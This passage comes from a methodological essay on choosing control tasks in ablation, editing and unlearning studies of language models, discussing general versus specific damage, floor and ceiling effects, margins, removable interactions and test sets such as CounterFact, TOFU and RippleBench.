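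A matrix also makes general damage easier to recognise. In the first section's algebra, general damage lowers a task's score by G × F points, where G is the ablation's general damage and F is the task's fragility. If there were no other damage, every row would be a scaled copy of every other row, with large losses across the row of a destructive ablation and down the column of a fragile task. Specific damage appears as a loss larger than expected from both its row and its column.

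If two ablations caused only general damage to two tasks, the product of the diagonal cells would equal the product of the other two. In the table for chief executives and tickers, the diagonal product is 87 × 76 = 6,612 and the other is 50 × 70 = 3,500, so the diagonal product is nearly twice as large, even though the losses in all four cells are severe. This is a weaker form of the double dissociation in the first section, because each ablation harms its own task most but also harms the other.

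### Twelve relations in Llama-2

In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied twelve relations in the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023. The relations again included companies' chief executives, as well as company headquarters, people's mothers and fathers, and the countries and continents of landmarks.

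To find the neurons for a relation, Liu and colleagues collected prompts about it that the model answered correctly, and four times as many prompts about the other relations. They ranked neurons by how well each one's average output on a prompt separated the two groups. They then zeroed the outputs of the top 3,000, about 0.4 per cent of the neurons in the smaller model's MLP layers, and asked 50 new questions about each of the twelve relations. The new questions about a relation shared no entities with the prompts used to find its neurons, so the ablation could not succeed merely by zeroing neurons for particular companies or people.

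Accuracy on the target fell noticeably for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. But several of the other cells would have changed the verdict of a study with a single control:

- Zeroing the neurons for a person's professional sport greatly harmed questions about the position that an athlete plays. Zeroing the neurons for position did not do the same to sport. A study of this pair would find specificity or not depending on which relation it took as the target.
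- In the 13-billion-weight model, the ablation for landmarks' countries removed every correct answer about them and also strongly affected several other relations to do with location. That is a whole row of damage.
- Also in that model, questions about people's mothers and occupations suffered from the ablations for other relations. Those are columns of damage, and suggest fragile tasks.
- In both models, zeroing the neurons for chief executives slightly improved accuracy on companies' headquarters.

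The last result is surprising given the Bloomberg study, where an ablation aimed at chief executives badly damaged answers about tickers. Questions about headquarters differ from questions about tickers, and the studies used different models. How the researchers chose the units may also matter. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues chose the units nearest to "CEO", which may include neurons that respond to anything about companies. Liu and colleagues favoured neurons that respond to chief executives and respond less to the other eleven relations.

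The method selects neurons partly for their weak response to the same relations that later serve as controls. This makes the rest of the matrix look better than it would for relations outside the study. The test questions are new, but they cover the relations used in the selection, which did not include stock tickers. Leaving a few relations out of the selection and using them only as controls would give a fairer test.

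The method also did not remove all trace of companies in general. The neurons for chief executives overlapped considerably with those for headquarters and, in the larger model, with neurons that Liu and colleagues found separately for the concept of a company. Yet ablating the neurons for chief executives did not make the model worse at answering questions about headquarters, so counting shared neurons cannot replace testing the model on those questions.

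Small changes in this matrix deserve little weight. With 50 questions per relation, one answer shifts the result by at least 2 points, so the slight improvement on headquarters may reflect only a couple of answers. Each matrix also has 132 cells off the diagonal, so some will look interesting by chance. The pattern of improvements also changed with model size. Zeroing the neurons for landmarks' countries improved answers about their continents in the smaller model but worsened them in the larger one.

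The matrix also depends on the size of the ablation. Liu and colleagues tried ten sizes between 10 and 50,000 neurons. Average accuracy on the other relations stayed stable until they had zeroed somewhere between 3,000 and 10,000 neurons. They chose 3,000 partly because accuracy on these controls was still stable at that size. Zeroing 50,000 neurons for the headquarters relation brought accuracy on all the relations close to zero, although most other ablations of that size left some knowledge of the other relations.

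### Six cultures, each with its own language

A matrix with a clear pattern can still be ambiguous if two factors always vary together. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) looked for neurons that handle aspects of a particular culture, such as its proverbs, values and manners. They compared six cultures, each paired with one language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian.

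They first measured how often each neuron was active on texts from each of the six cultures. They scaled each neuron's six frequencies to add up to 1 and calculated their entropy, which is low when a neuron is active mostly for one culture and high when it is equally active for all. The 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy were classified as culture neurons. They found language neurons with a similar search on Wikipedia articles in the six languages. Removing these from the culture neurons left what they call pure culture neurons, on average 56.7 per cent of the original set.

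Namazifard and Galke zeroed each set in four models and measured the change in perplexity on 100,000 tokens of new text from each culture. Perplexity rose on text from the culture whose neurons they had zeroed and changed very little on text from the other five. Zeroing the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing only the pure culture neurons raised perplexity by about 76.3 per cent as much as zeroing the full set of culture neurons.

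The small effects on the other five cultures are good evidence against general damage, but much weaker evidence that the neurons store culture. Every control differs from the target in both language and culture, so an ablation that removed only the ability to read Danish would also raise perplexity on the Danish texts and leave it unchanged on the rest.

The researchers removed the language neurons to address this problem, but how well that works depends on the cut-off. A neuron just outside the 1 per cent most specific to Danish does not count as a language neuron, so it can end up in the pure culture set even if it mostly handles Danish grammar. The 76.3 per cent is therefore the share of the effect that remains after removing the most obvious language neurons, and some of it may still be due to language.

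Useful additions to the matrix would be texts that share the target's language but have little to do with its culture, such as a Danish manual for a washing machine. If zeroing the pure culture neurons for Danish raised perplexity on Danish proverbs but not on the manual, loss of the language would no longer be a good explanation. Adding more cultures with their own languages would enlarge the matrix without separating culture from language.

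## What goes wrong when the control is general knowledge that small models already hold?

The ablation aimed at chief executives damaged recall of capital cities less than it damaged performance on the other control tasks, possibly because capitals have so little to do with companies or people's names. Another possible reason is that language models have learned capitals so thoroughly that even serious damage rarely changes an answer. To the extent that the second explanation is right, using capitals as the control would make almost any ablation look specific to its target.

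### A control needs room to fall

There is still a good case for using well-known facts, because a control task can reveal damage only if the intact model gets a fair share of the answers right. Suppose a small model knows 2 per cent of the answers on a difficult control task. An ablation that completely wrecks the model will lower that score by only 2 points, and the researchers may conclude that it left the control task unaffected. This is a floor effect, in which the score starts so close to chance that it has little room to fall. If each question has four options, chance is 25 per cent, so a model that scores 27 per cent also has only about 2 points to lose.

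In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on the atomic numbers of the chemical elements. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights got 96.6 per cent right, Qwen 2.5 with half a billion got 53.4, and Gemma 3 with 270 million got 1.7. Atomic numbers would therefore be useless as a control for this Gemma model. They can also fail as a control in larger models if the questions are about rarely mentioned elements. When the researchers sorted the elements by how often they appear in training text, a model with 1.4 billion weights got only 17 per cent right for the rarest fifth.

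Facts as familiar as capitals keep scores off the floor, but they can cause a ceiling effect. Pouransari and colleagues then gave the three models extra weights for storing facts. Gemma's score on atomic numbers rose to 49.2 per cent and Qwen's to 90.4, but Llama's stayed at 96.6. Llama had so little room to improve that the test could hardly show whether it had gained anything.

A control score near the ceiling can also hide harm from the ablation. A score of 97 has plenty of room to fall, but an answer counts as right however small its margin over the alternatives, so the ablation can shrink that margin without lowering the score.

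### Do rare facts break first?

Evidence that damage falls hardest on unusual material predates today's language models. In the 2019 paper *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Sara Hooker and colleagues pruned image classifiers by permanently setting a large share of their weights to zero. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the damage was concentrated in a small part of the test set, and many of the affected images were atypical examples of their class.

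*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) tests more directly whether facts that occur often in the training text are harder to remove from a language model. It uses unlearning, which means training a finished model further so that it stops giving certain answers.

The researchers trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, showing them one group's biographies ten times as often as the others. They made one copy of a model unlearn where the people in the frequent group worked, and another copy unlearn the same about an equally large rare group. In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about employers fell below 20 per cent for both groups. But when the models completed biographies instead of answering questions, the copy that had unlearned the frequent group's employers scored about 20 points higher on them than the other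 copy did on the rare group's. Larger models showed the same kind of gap. The exception was a variant in which the models learned to answer "I don't know", which left almost all the biographies intact in both groups and so provided little evidence about the effect of frequency.

The second experiment used OLMo-7B, whose training text is public. Krishnan and colleagues counted how often each country and its capital appeared within 200 tokens of each other, then made the model unlearn either rare pairs, such as Aruba and Oranjestad, or frequent ones, such as France and Paris. Unlearning removed the rare capitals faster and more completely. They got similar results with pairs of books and authors and with a mixed set of facts from Wikipedia.

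Because this comparison is only among capitals, the question and the kind of answer stay the same, so subject matter can't explain why some capitals took longer to unlearn. The capitals may still differ in other ways, since those of small countries often have long or unusual names. Unlearning adjusts weights throughout the model, so the result is only indirect evidence about ablation.

Capitals seem to be unusually common facts. In the medium-frequency groups, a typical country and capital appeared together about 202,000 times, and a typical book and author about 7,400 times. This fits the Bloomberg study, where authors proved more fragile than capitals. GPT-2 and OPT learned from different text than OLMo did, but books and authors probably don't outnumber countries and capitals there either.

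Countries and their capitals also vary widely in how often they appear together. China and Beijing did so 28 million times, and the rarest pair only once. So even a control made entirely of capitals is likely to contain a few fragile facts among many robust ones.

Pouransari and colleagues attribute the poor recall of rare elements to the fact that every piece of training text changes the same weights. Text on other subjects therefore gradually overwrites a fact that seldom comes up, while repetition keeps refreshing a frequent one.

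The researchers designed their own model to avoid this, and it allows something close to an ablation. It has a small main model and a large bank of extra weights, divided into blocks by topic. For each question, the system fetches the blocks for the matching topics, which add about a tenth to the size of the main model. The researchers also trained a generic set of extra weights of the same size for use on any topic. Replacing the fetched weights with the generic ones removes what the model learned about the topic without making the model smaller.

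They sorted thirteen standard tests into those that need mostly common knowledge and those that need more specific knowledge. In main models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion weights, the swap lowered scores by 4.6, 4.1 and 3.6 points on the specific-knowledge tests, but by only 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 points on the common-knowledge tests. The design partly creates this contrast by steering rare facts into the bank, and an ordinary model may not separate rare facts from common knowledge so neatly. Even so, a common-knowledge control would mislead here. The swap removes specific knowledge on every topic the tests cover, but someone who compared just one of those topics with a common-knowledge test could easily think that only that topic had suffered.

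### A toy model with no specificity at all

A small calculation shows how large the error can get. The answer margin is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong answer. The model answers correctly if the margin is positive and wrongly if it is negative.

Suppose the margins on the target questions are normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The control questions are about facts that appeared far more often in the training data, so suppose their margins have a mean of 5 and the same standard deviation. The intact model then correctly answers 97.7 per cent of the target questions and almost all the control questions.

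The targeted ablation lowers every margin by 3, whatever the question is about, while the comparison ablation lowers them all by 0.5. The units in the targeted ablation affect the margins more, but they have no special connection with the target.

After the targeted ablation, the target margins average −1, so only the 15.9 per cent of questions that lie more than one standard deviation above the mean stay right. The control margins still average 2, so 97.7 per cent of those answers stay right. After the comparison ablation, the target margins average 1.5 and the control margins 4.5, so 93.3 per cent of target answers and practically 100 per cent of control answers stay right.

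The first row of the table shows these four accuracies, with A and B for the target task and C and D for the control. The only change in the second row is that the targeted ablation lowers target margins by 3 but control margins by only 0.5, which is no more than the comparison ablation lowers them, so all of its extra harm is specific to the target. The third row shows the published scores for OPT-1.3B after Armengol-Estapé and colleagues zeroed 2 per cent of its MLP keys.

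| | A | B | C | D | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, no specificity | 15.9 | 93.3 | 97.7 | 100.0 | 75.2 |
| Toy model, complete specificity | 15.9 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 77.5 |
| OPT-1.3B, chief executives and capitals | 18.50 | 86.80 | 98.12 | 97.37 | 69.05 |

An ablation with no specificity gets a difference in differences of 75 points, which most researchers would consider a strong result. A completely specific ablation scores only about 2 points higher, so with a control this robust, accuracy barely distinguishes the two.

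In the first section, the spurious part of the difference was (G − g)(F − f), where F and f were the fragility of the two tasks. The toy model shows one way that fragility can differ. Every question loses the same margin, and the target questions fail first only because their margins start closer to zero.

The row for OPT-1.3B looks much like the toy rows. This suggests that the published pattern can arise without any specificity, but not that it did.

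The fit to the first row isn't perfect either. In the toy model, the targeted ablation lowers the control score by 2 points and the comparison ablation doesn't lower it at all. OPT-1.3B, however, lost slightly more capitals under the random ablation than under the targeted one. A mixed set of capitals could produce that. If one capital in forty fails at the slightest damage and the rest have margins with a mean of 6, the same two unspecific ablations leave 97.4 and 97.5 per cent of the capitals, close to the published 98.1 and 97.4. Such a mixture is quite plausible because the frequencies of capitals vary so widely.

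### Measuring margins instead of accuracy

Margins would distinguish the two toy ablations. In the unspecific case, the gap between the comparison and targeted ablations is 2.5 on both the target and control questions, so the difference in differences is zero. In the specific case, the difference is 2.5 − 0 = 2.5. This measure detects damage even when control accuracy is at its ceiling, because the margin on "Paris" shrinks long before the answer changes.

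Accuracy records only which token scored highest, but the model computes a score for every token, so recording margins takes almost no extra computation. Duan and colleagues already used a measure similar to margins.

But the toy model makes it look too easy, because it assumes that general damage takes the same amount from every margin. General damage might instead shrink margins in proportion. If it halves them, the control margins fall from a mean of 5 to 2.5 and the target margins from 2 to 1. The control loses 2.5 and the target only 1, so a harmful but unspecific ablation looks as if it were aimed at capitals. Researchers don't generally know which kind of damage an ablation does. A cautious researcher would report the loss of margin both in absolute terms and as a share of the original margin, and would put more trust in a claim of specificity that holds up on both measures.

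A margin between ready-made options may also miss damage to free answers. When Krishnan and colleagues checked what else their unlearned models had lost, the models had become considerably worse at answering questions freely, but their scores had not dropped on small versions of MMLU and HellaSwag, which compare the probabilities of ready-made options. It is safer to compute the margin on the same prompts and answers used to measure accuracy.

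### Interactions that vanish on another scale

Psychologists have known this problem for decades as one of interpreting interactions. An interaction occurs when the effect of one factor depends on another. Here, the difference in differences measures how much the effect of the choice of units depends on the task. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that results expressed as the probability of a response matter only for what they reveal about some underlying quantity, and that conclusions are meaningful only if researchers specify how the probability maps onto that quantity.

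In the toy model, the underlying quantity is the margin and the response probability is the accuracy. Accuracy changes steeply with margin near zero and hardly at all far above it. Losing 2.5 units of margin therefore lowers accuracy by 77 points on the target, where the curve is steep, and by 2 points on the control, where it is almost flat. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) describes the same mechanism in general terms, as two effects that add up and a measure that is not a linear function of the underlying quantity.

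An interaction is removable if rescaling the scores without changing their order makes it disappear. In the four-cell design, the interaction is always removable if A is the lowest of the four accuracies and D is the highest. The toy scores, in order, are 15.9, 93.3, 97.7 and 100. Stretching the scale between 97.7 and 100 until that gap is as long as the one between 15.9 and 93.3 makes the two effects equal. Converting accuracies back into margins stretches the scale in this way.

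That is a problem for ablation studies, because most successful ones find that A is lowest and D is highest. Researchers hope that the targeted ablation will ruin the target task, and they usually expect it to harm the control at least slightly more than random zeroing does. Garcia-Marques and colleagues put the warning differently in their paper's subtitle, which says that the smallest effect in a two-by-two design is always uninterpretable. Such a design has one effect for each factor and one for the interaction, and the interaction is always the smallest of the three when A is lowest and D is highest.

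A removable interaction may still be real. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) explain in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* that it depends on the measurement scale, so it doesn't allow unambiguous conclusions about the underlying processes. Someone with good reasons to prefer one scale can still interpret the interaction on that scale.

The interaction in the earlier GPT-NeoX-20B result is removable, since A is the model's lowest score and D its highest. OPT-1.3B is a borderline case. Its C is higher than its D, and stretching the scale cannot turn a small gain on capitals into a large loss. But the gap between C and D is 0.75 points, and scores on capitals varied by about 1 point between random ablations, so whether the interaction is removable depends on one or two capitals.

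The choice of scale also changes what the other control tasks show. If margins are roughly normally distributed, each accuracy can be converted into the mean margin's distance from zero in standard deviations. Measured this way, the targeted ablation lowered the OPT models' margins on chief executives by about 2.2 standard deviations more than the random ablation did, compared with about 2.0 for stock tickers, 1.1 for authors and directors, and roughly zero for capitals. These are crude estimates from rounded accuracies, but the 25-point difference between chief executives and tickers mostly disappears, which adds to the earlier evidence that the ablation removed knowledge of companies in general. The difference between chief executives and the author and director tasks remains. Those tasks are much easier to disrupt than capitals and still fell less than the target, so they are decent evidence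 that some of the specificity was real.

### The same problem in patients

Neuropsychologists face an older form of this puzzle. After a stroke, a patient may still be able to add small numbers but no longer be able to do long division. The stroke may have damaged something that only division needs. Or both tasks may draw on one shared resource, such as attention, and division fails first because it needs more of it. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice discussed the second possibility as a "resource artefact" in his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*. In the toy model, the shared resource is whatever keeps all margins high, and the target questions fail first when it is damaged because their margins are the smallest.

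A double dissociation is good evidence against a resource artefact, because damage to the shared resource cannot leave a patient able to divide but unable to add. The same holds in the toy model. Control margins start 3 units higher than target margins and keep that lead when an ablation lowers both by the same amount, so such an ablation cannot make the model fail the control task and still pass the target task.

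The obvious test is to ablate weights related to capitals and check whether the model gets worse at recalling capitals but can still recall chief executives. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues did not run this test. They searched for weights related to chief executives, tickers, authors and directors, but used capitals only as a control.

The test would be demanding, since the ablation has to remove very robust facts while leaving more fragile ones intact. Success would be strong evidence against a resource artefact, but failure would be much less informative. The search might have picked the wrong units, or the model might store facts as common as the names of capital cities in so many places that no small ablation could remove them.

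### A partial substitute in the published scores

The study's own results provide some of the missing evidence when ablations of different sizes are compared. The table below compares a targeted ablation of 0.1 per cent of MLP keys with a random ablation of twenty times as many.

| Model | Chief executives, targeted 0.1% | Chief executives, random 2% | Capitals, targeted 0.1% | Capitals, random 2% |
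|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (355M) | 76.67 | 83.12 | 94.04 | 92.97 |
| OPT-1.3B | 78.42 | 86.80 | 99.85 | 97.37 |
| OPT-6.7B | 69.05 | 86.63 | 100.00 | 98.09 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 35.10 | 75.88 | 89.67 | 96.01 |

In the first three models, the small targeted ablation harmed performance on chief executives more than the large random ablation did, but harmed performance on capitals less. General damage alone does not easily explain this. If the two ablations differed only in how much damage they did, the one that did more harm on chief executives would also do at least as much harm on capitals. This is true however robust the capitals are, and even if a few of them are fragile. Rescaling the scores can't remove the effect either, because its direction reverses between the tasks.

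So the toy model can roughly reproduce the published scores at 2 per cent, but not this comparison. Both instruction-tuned versions of OPT-1.3B (copies trained further to follow instructions) show the same reversal.

The evidence on capitals is weak, though. The gap is 2.5 points in OPT-1.3B, or about five capitals if all countries were in the test, and 1.1 points in GPT-2, which is less than the variation between random ablations. The models also answered the same questions, and most of them are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

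GPT-NeoX-20B doesn't show the reversal. In that model, the small targeted ablation did more harm on both tasks, so greater general damage is still a possible explanation, as it was at 2 per cent.

Even a real reversal shows only that the two ablations did different kinds of damage, not what the targeted one removed.

### Objections to double dissociations

Even a clean reverse test may not settle the matter. In *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), David Plaut examined an artificial neural network that pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Damage in one place hurt its reading of abstract words more, and damage elsewhere hurt its reading of concrete words more. The network showed this double dissociation even though it had no separate component for either kind of word. Plaut also looked at many lesions of equal severity and found that their effects varied enough to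 make conclusions from single cases risky.

How much this matters depends on what an ablation study claims. Plaut's network did rely on some parts more for abstract words than for concrete ones. A double dissociation supports the claim that a model relies on certain units more for chief executives than for capitals, but it isn't enough to show that those units are a separate store of chief executives' names.

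In *What Can We Infer from Double Dissociations?* (2003), John Dunn and Kim Kirsner made the more general objection that a double dissociation does not logically imply separate mental functions. The same problem could arise in a language model. Questions about chief executives and about capitals both require the model to recognise the subject and then produce a name. Company names often run to several tokens, so questions about chief executives might depend more on the units that recognise the subject, and questions about capitals more on the units that produce the answer. Ablating each group in turn could then give a double dissociation even if neither group stored the facts for either task.

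## How should unrelated control tasks be chosen?

Questions about capitals differ from questions about chief executives in subject, entities named, relation and type of answer. In the Bloomberg study, an ablation spared recall of capitals but damaged recall of tickers, authors and directors, and it's hard to tell which of these differences explains why the ablation spared capitals. Researchers can learn more by using several controls that each share a particular feature with the target.

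### What a control can share with the target

The table below lists six ways in which a control can resemble the target or differ from it, with examples for chief executives.

| Dimension | A control that shares it can detect | A control that differs can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Loss of business knowledge in general (stock tickers) | Damage outside business (capitals) |
| Entities | Loss of the ability to recognise the companies (their headquarters) | Loss that reaches beyond these companies (chief executives of other firms) |
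| Relation | Loss of the link from an organisation to its leader (heads of government) | Loss of other facts about the companies (founders) |
| Answer type | Loss of people's names (film directors) | Damage to other kinds of answer (headquarters cities) |
| Question format | Loss of the ability to complete a short prompt (any control in the same format) | Damage that also affects other formats (multiple choice) |
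| Source of the answer | Loss of recall from memory in general (any stored fact) | Loss of the ability to understand the question or produce a name (a reading task) |

A drop on one control usually has several possible explanations, because the control shares more than one thing with the target. Comparing controls helps narrow down the explanations. Suppose a model can no longer name companies' founders but can still name the cities where the companies have their headquarters. It must still recognise the companies, so the loss probably involves people's names or the links between companies and people. If it can also still name film directors, it hasn't lost people's names in general.

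A reading task puts the answer in the prompt, as in "Ada Quill runs Norvale Steel. The chief executive of Norvale Steel is". The model has to understand the question, find the name and output it, but doesn't have to recall anything. If the ablated model fails this task, its failure to name real chief executives may have little to do with stored facts. A task like this would have helped interpret the ablation of GPT-2's attention weights, which harmed recall of both tickers and capitals.

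### Near and far controls

A near control shares a lot with the target, such as its entities, relation or answer type, and a far control shares little. Far controls are most informative when accuracy on them falls. Suppose the target is facts about chief executives and the far control is facts about capitals. If accuracy falls on both, general damage is the likely cause. If it falls only on chief executives, the ablation may still have removed everything the model had stored about business.

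Near controls are most informative when accuracy on them does not fall after the ablation. If a model can still name the founders of the target companies, it can still recognise those companies, retrieve facts about them and output a person's name. The ablation must then have removed something narrower, unless facts about founders are more resistant to ablation. A drop in accuracy on founders is harder to interpret, because it could come from losing knowledge that both tasks use or from general damage to the model. Researchers need a far control to tell these apart.

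One way to make a very near control is to split a single set of questions at random. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) did this with 363 common-sense questions in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*. They searched GPT-2 for weights it needed for the facts behind one half, and set those weights to zero. After they trained the model to answer questions of this kind, its accuracy was on average 3.6 points lower on the targeted half than on the other half.

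A random split makes the halves alike in format, subject and fragility, apart from chance differences. This makes the comparison about as fair as it can be, although 3.6 points is only six or seven questions out of about 180.

Whether the names of other chief executives can serve as a control depends on the claim. If researchers claim to have found where a model stores the names of 250 particular chief executives, the model should still recall the names of another 250 after the ablation. If they claim to have found where it stores the names of chief executives in general, the model should lose the other 250 too, so those names belong to the target task.

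### Near facts that ought to change

Some questions look like near controls but have answers that depend on the target. Someone who doesn't know who runs Citigroup can't work out where the head of Citigroup was born, so a wrong answer to that question after the ablation is not a side effect.

This difficulty is familiar from research on model editing, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer. Editing one fact can require changes to others. *RippleEdits*, a hand-labelled test set from 2023, checks whether an edited model gets those other facts right. In an example from *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025), a model edited to learn that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp should also answer that he is the sibling of Lily-Rose Depp.

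Other changes have no such justification. Rinberg and colleagues mention two researchers who often appear together in the training text but work on unrelated things. Trying to remove knowledge of one from a model may also suppress knowledge of the other, and a test built only from logical relations would miss this.

A simple rule is that a person who had never learned the target fact should still be able to answer the control question. For example, someone who had never learned the name of Citigroup's chief executive could still know where the company has its headquarters, so that question can serve as a control. Questions that fail this test can help check whether the ablation removed the target knowledge. A model that has lost the names of chief executives should also do badly on questions that require those names as a first step, unless it has memorised the final answers separately.

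### How existing test sets grade distance

Most ready-made sets of near and far controls come from research on editing and unlearning, but researchers can also use them to test ablated models.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) measures how specific an edit is using *CounterFact*, a collection of 21,919 false statements for testing edits. The controls are very close to the edited fact, with the same relation and the same true answer but a different subject. For example, an edit might make a model answer that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English. One control is the fact that Montesquieu's native language is French. If the edited model now prefers "English" for Montesquieu as well, the edit has spread beyond its target.

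The approach suits relations in which many subjects share an answer, such as languages or countries. It doesn't work well for chief executives, because few people run two large companies.

*TOFU*, a test set for unlearning, has controls at three distances from the facts to be forgotten. To build it, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They trained models on all 200, then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The nearest control, called the retain set, has questions about other invented authors. The next covers real authors, and the furthest covers general world facts. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) gives their sizes as 400, 100 and 117 questions.

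The retain set is an unusually good match for the target. Both consist of questions about invented people, in the same style, which the model learned in the same round of training. Neither appeared thousands of times on the internet. The two sets should therefore differ much less in fragility than facts about capitals and chief executives do.

The two further controls are less well matched. The model learned about real authors during its original training, and Maini and colleagues score these questions as multiple choice, using the model's probabilities for the options. For the invented authors, they use the probability of the full answer. If accuracy falls less on real authors than on the retain set, this may be because the subject is less closely related, because the facts are harder to disrupt or because the measure is different. Maini and colleagues also combine the three controls into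 a single score for the model's usefulness. This makes methods easier to rank but doesn't show where the damage occurred.

*RippleBench* offers a much finer scale. Rinberg and colleagues started from the WMDP questions on hazardous biology and built their controls in four steps:

1. A language model named the main topic of each question, such as the anthrax bacterium, which gave 584 topics in all.
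2. For each topic, a search program ranked the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles by comparing vectors computed from their text.
3. The language model extracted facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them.
4. The researchers compared accuracy before and after unlearning at each distance from the target.

The ten articles nearest to influenza B virus include other influenza viruses. Articles ranked between 250 and 500 cover subjects such as herd immunity and DNA sequencing, and most of those beyond 500 are unrelated, such as lists of films.

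The researchers tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, and all eight reduced accuracy most on questions close to the target. With one method, ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as questions got further from the target, but two others caused large losses at every distance. The same unlearned models had shown only minimal losses in earlier tests on the broad MMLU exam.

The original model was about equally accurate at all distances, so the pattern isn't simply a result of the near questions being harder. Its answer margins may still have differed between distances.

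Rank is only a rough measure of how closely an article is related to the target. Wikipedia has many articles related to influenza, so the one ranked 400th may still be closely related, whereas for the Hadza people of Tanzania the 50th may already be unrelated. Names with two meanings also produce errors. For example, the article ranked nearest to Agent Orange, the herbicide, is about an album of the same name. Rinberg and colleagues asked people which of two topics was closer to the target. People's answers matched the ranking 85 to 97 per cent of the time if one topic was very near and the other distant, but agreement fell to chance if both were distant. Comparing broad bands of distance is therefore safer than comparing individual ranks.

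The correct answers are also unevenly spread across the letters, with C correct for 44.1 per cent of the questions and B for another 37.6 per cent. This could distort comparisons between a model before and after unlearning, if the damage changes which letter the model picks when it doesn't know the answer. Rinberg and colleagues argue that it doesn't affect such comparisons, because both versions answer the same questions, but a damaged model that always picked C would score 44 per cent, and one that always picked D would score 8 per cent. Anyone using these questions on ablated models should shuffle the answer options first.

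*RippleBench* also grades distance only by subject matter. Every question has the same format, and the ranking doesn't distinguish a change of relation from a change of entity or answer type. A version about chief executives could show how far damage spreads from business into other subjects, but researchers would still need to write questions that test whether the damage extends to people's names.

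### Prompts that bring up the target

Even well-chosen control facts can fail to reveal damage if the prompts don't trigger it. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, made a stricter version of *CounterFact* by putting the edited statement before each control prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is".

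The table shows how often GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, gave the true answer a higher probability than the answer the edit inserted. ROME is an editing method that changes one MLP layer, and MEMIT is one that changes several. The fourth row gives results for ordinary training restricted to one layer.

| Version of GPT-J | Original control questions | With the edit in front |
|---|---|---|
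| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| Restricted training | 79% | 54% |

MEMIT looks almost harmless on the original questions, and ROME and restricted training are tied. But restricted training does best by a wide margin on the stricter questions. After a ROME edit, the model preferred the inserted answer for two-thirds of the control facts.

The edits cause only part of the fall. The unedited model also loses 20 points, probably because it tends to repeat a word it has just read. ROME scores 30 points below the unedited model, MEMIT 23 and restricted training 9, compared with 4, 1 and 4 on the original questions.

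Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured how much the edit changed the model's probabilities for all possible next words. An edit that makes the model place the Louvre in Rome may also make "Vatican" more likely, which can't be detected by comparing only the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome".

These results concern edits, which insert an answer that can then appear in the wrong place. An ablation inserts nothing, but unrelated control tasks could still miss some of the damage it does. Zeroing a neuron changes the output only when the neuron would otherwise have been active. If the ablated neurons respond to companies, a question about the capital of Kenya may not activate them. Researchers could put a sentence about a company before the question and compare how much accuracy falls in the ablated and intact models. A much larger drop in the ablated model would mean that the ablation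 disrupts the model's processing when business comes up, not only its recall of chief executives.

### Broad benchmarks as controls

Many researchers use a broad exam such as MMLU instead of writing their own controls. An experiment in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) shows what such an exam is useful for.

They developed the ELM method mentioned above, whose name stands for Erasure of Language Memory. It trains a model to treat texts on a dangerous subject as a novice would rather than an expert. A second part of the training, the retention term, keeps the model's predictions on other texts close to what they were. To find out what each part contributed, the researchers left them out one at a time. These are the results for Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights:

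| Version of Zephyr-7B | Hazardous biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4 | 58.5 |
| Full ELM | 29.7 | 56.6 |
| ELM without the retention term | 24.3 | 23.6 |

Guessing gives 25 per cent on both the biology test and MMLU. The version trained without the retention term does no better than that on either, and its score on a test of conversation, marked out of ten by another model, fell from 7.3 to 1.2. The training had ruined the model. The MMLU score makes this obvious, whereas biology alone would make this version seem the more successful one, because it has no detectable knowledge of the subject left.

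In a less extreme case from the same paper, Gandikota and colleagues tested an older unlearning method, RMU, on Llama3-8B. The model's biology score fell from 71.2 to 49.4 and its MMLU score from 62.1 to 40.1, a loss of about 22 points on each. These results show no sign of specificity, even though the model still scored well above chance on both tests. RMU was a competitor to the researchers' own method, so other settings might have given it a better result.

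A broad benchmark is much weaker evidence when the score holds up, because an average can hide large losses in a few subjects. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and full ELM lowered the average score by 1.9 points. If all subjects counted equally and the whole loss fell on three of them, those three would have lost about 36 points each. Gandikota and colleagues separately tested subjects close to the target and found slight losses, and they acknowledge that the method does some harm to neighbouring knowledge.

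MMLU can also miss failures in free text, as it did with Krishnan and colleagues' unlearned models. When the same Zephyr model was trained without ELM's third component, which keeps the text fluent, it scored 55.7 on MMLU, less than a point below full ELM, but produced gibberish when asked about biology.

### Choosing controls before seeing the results

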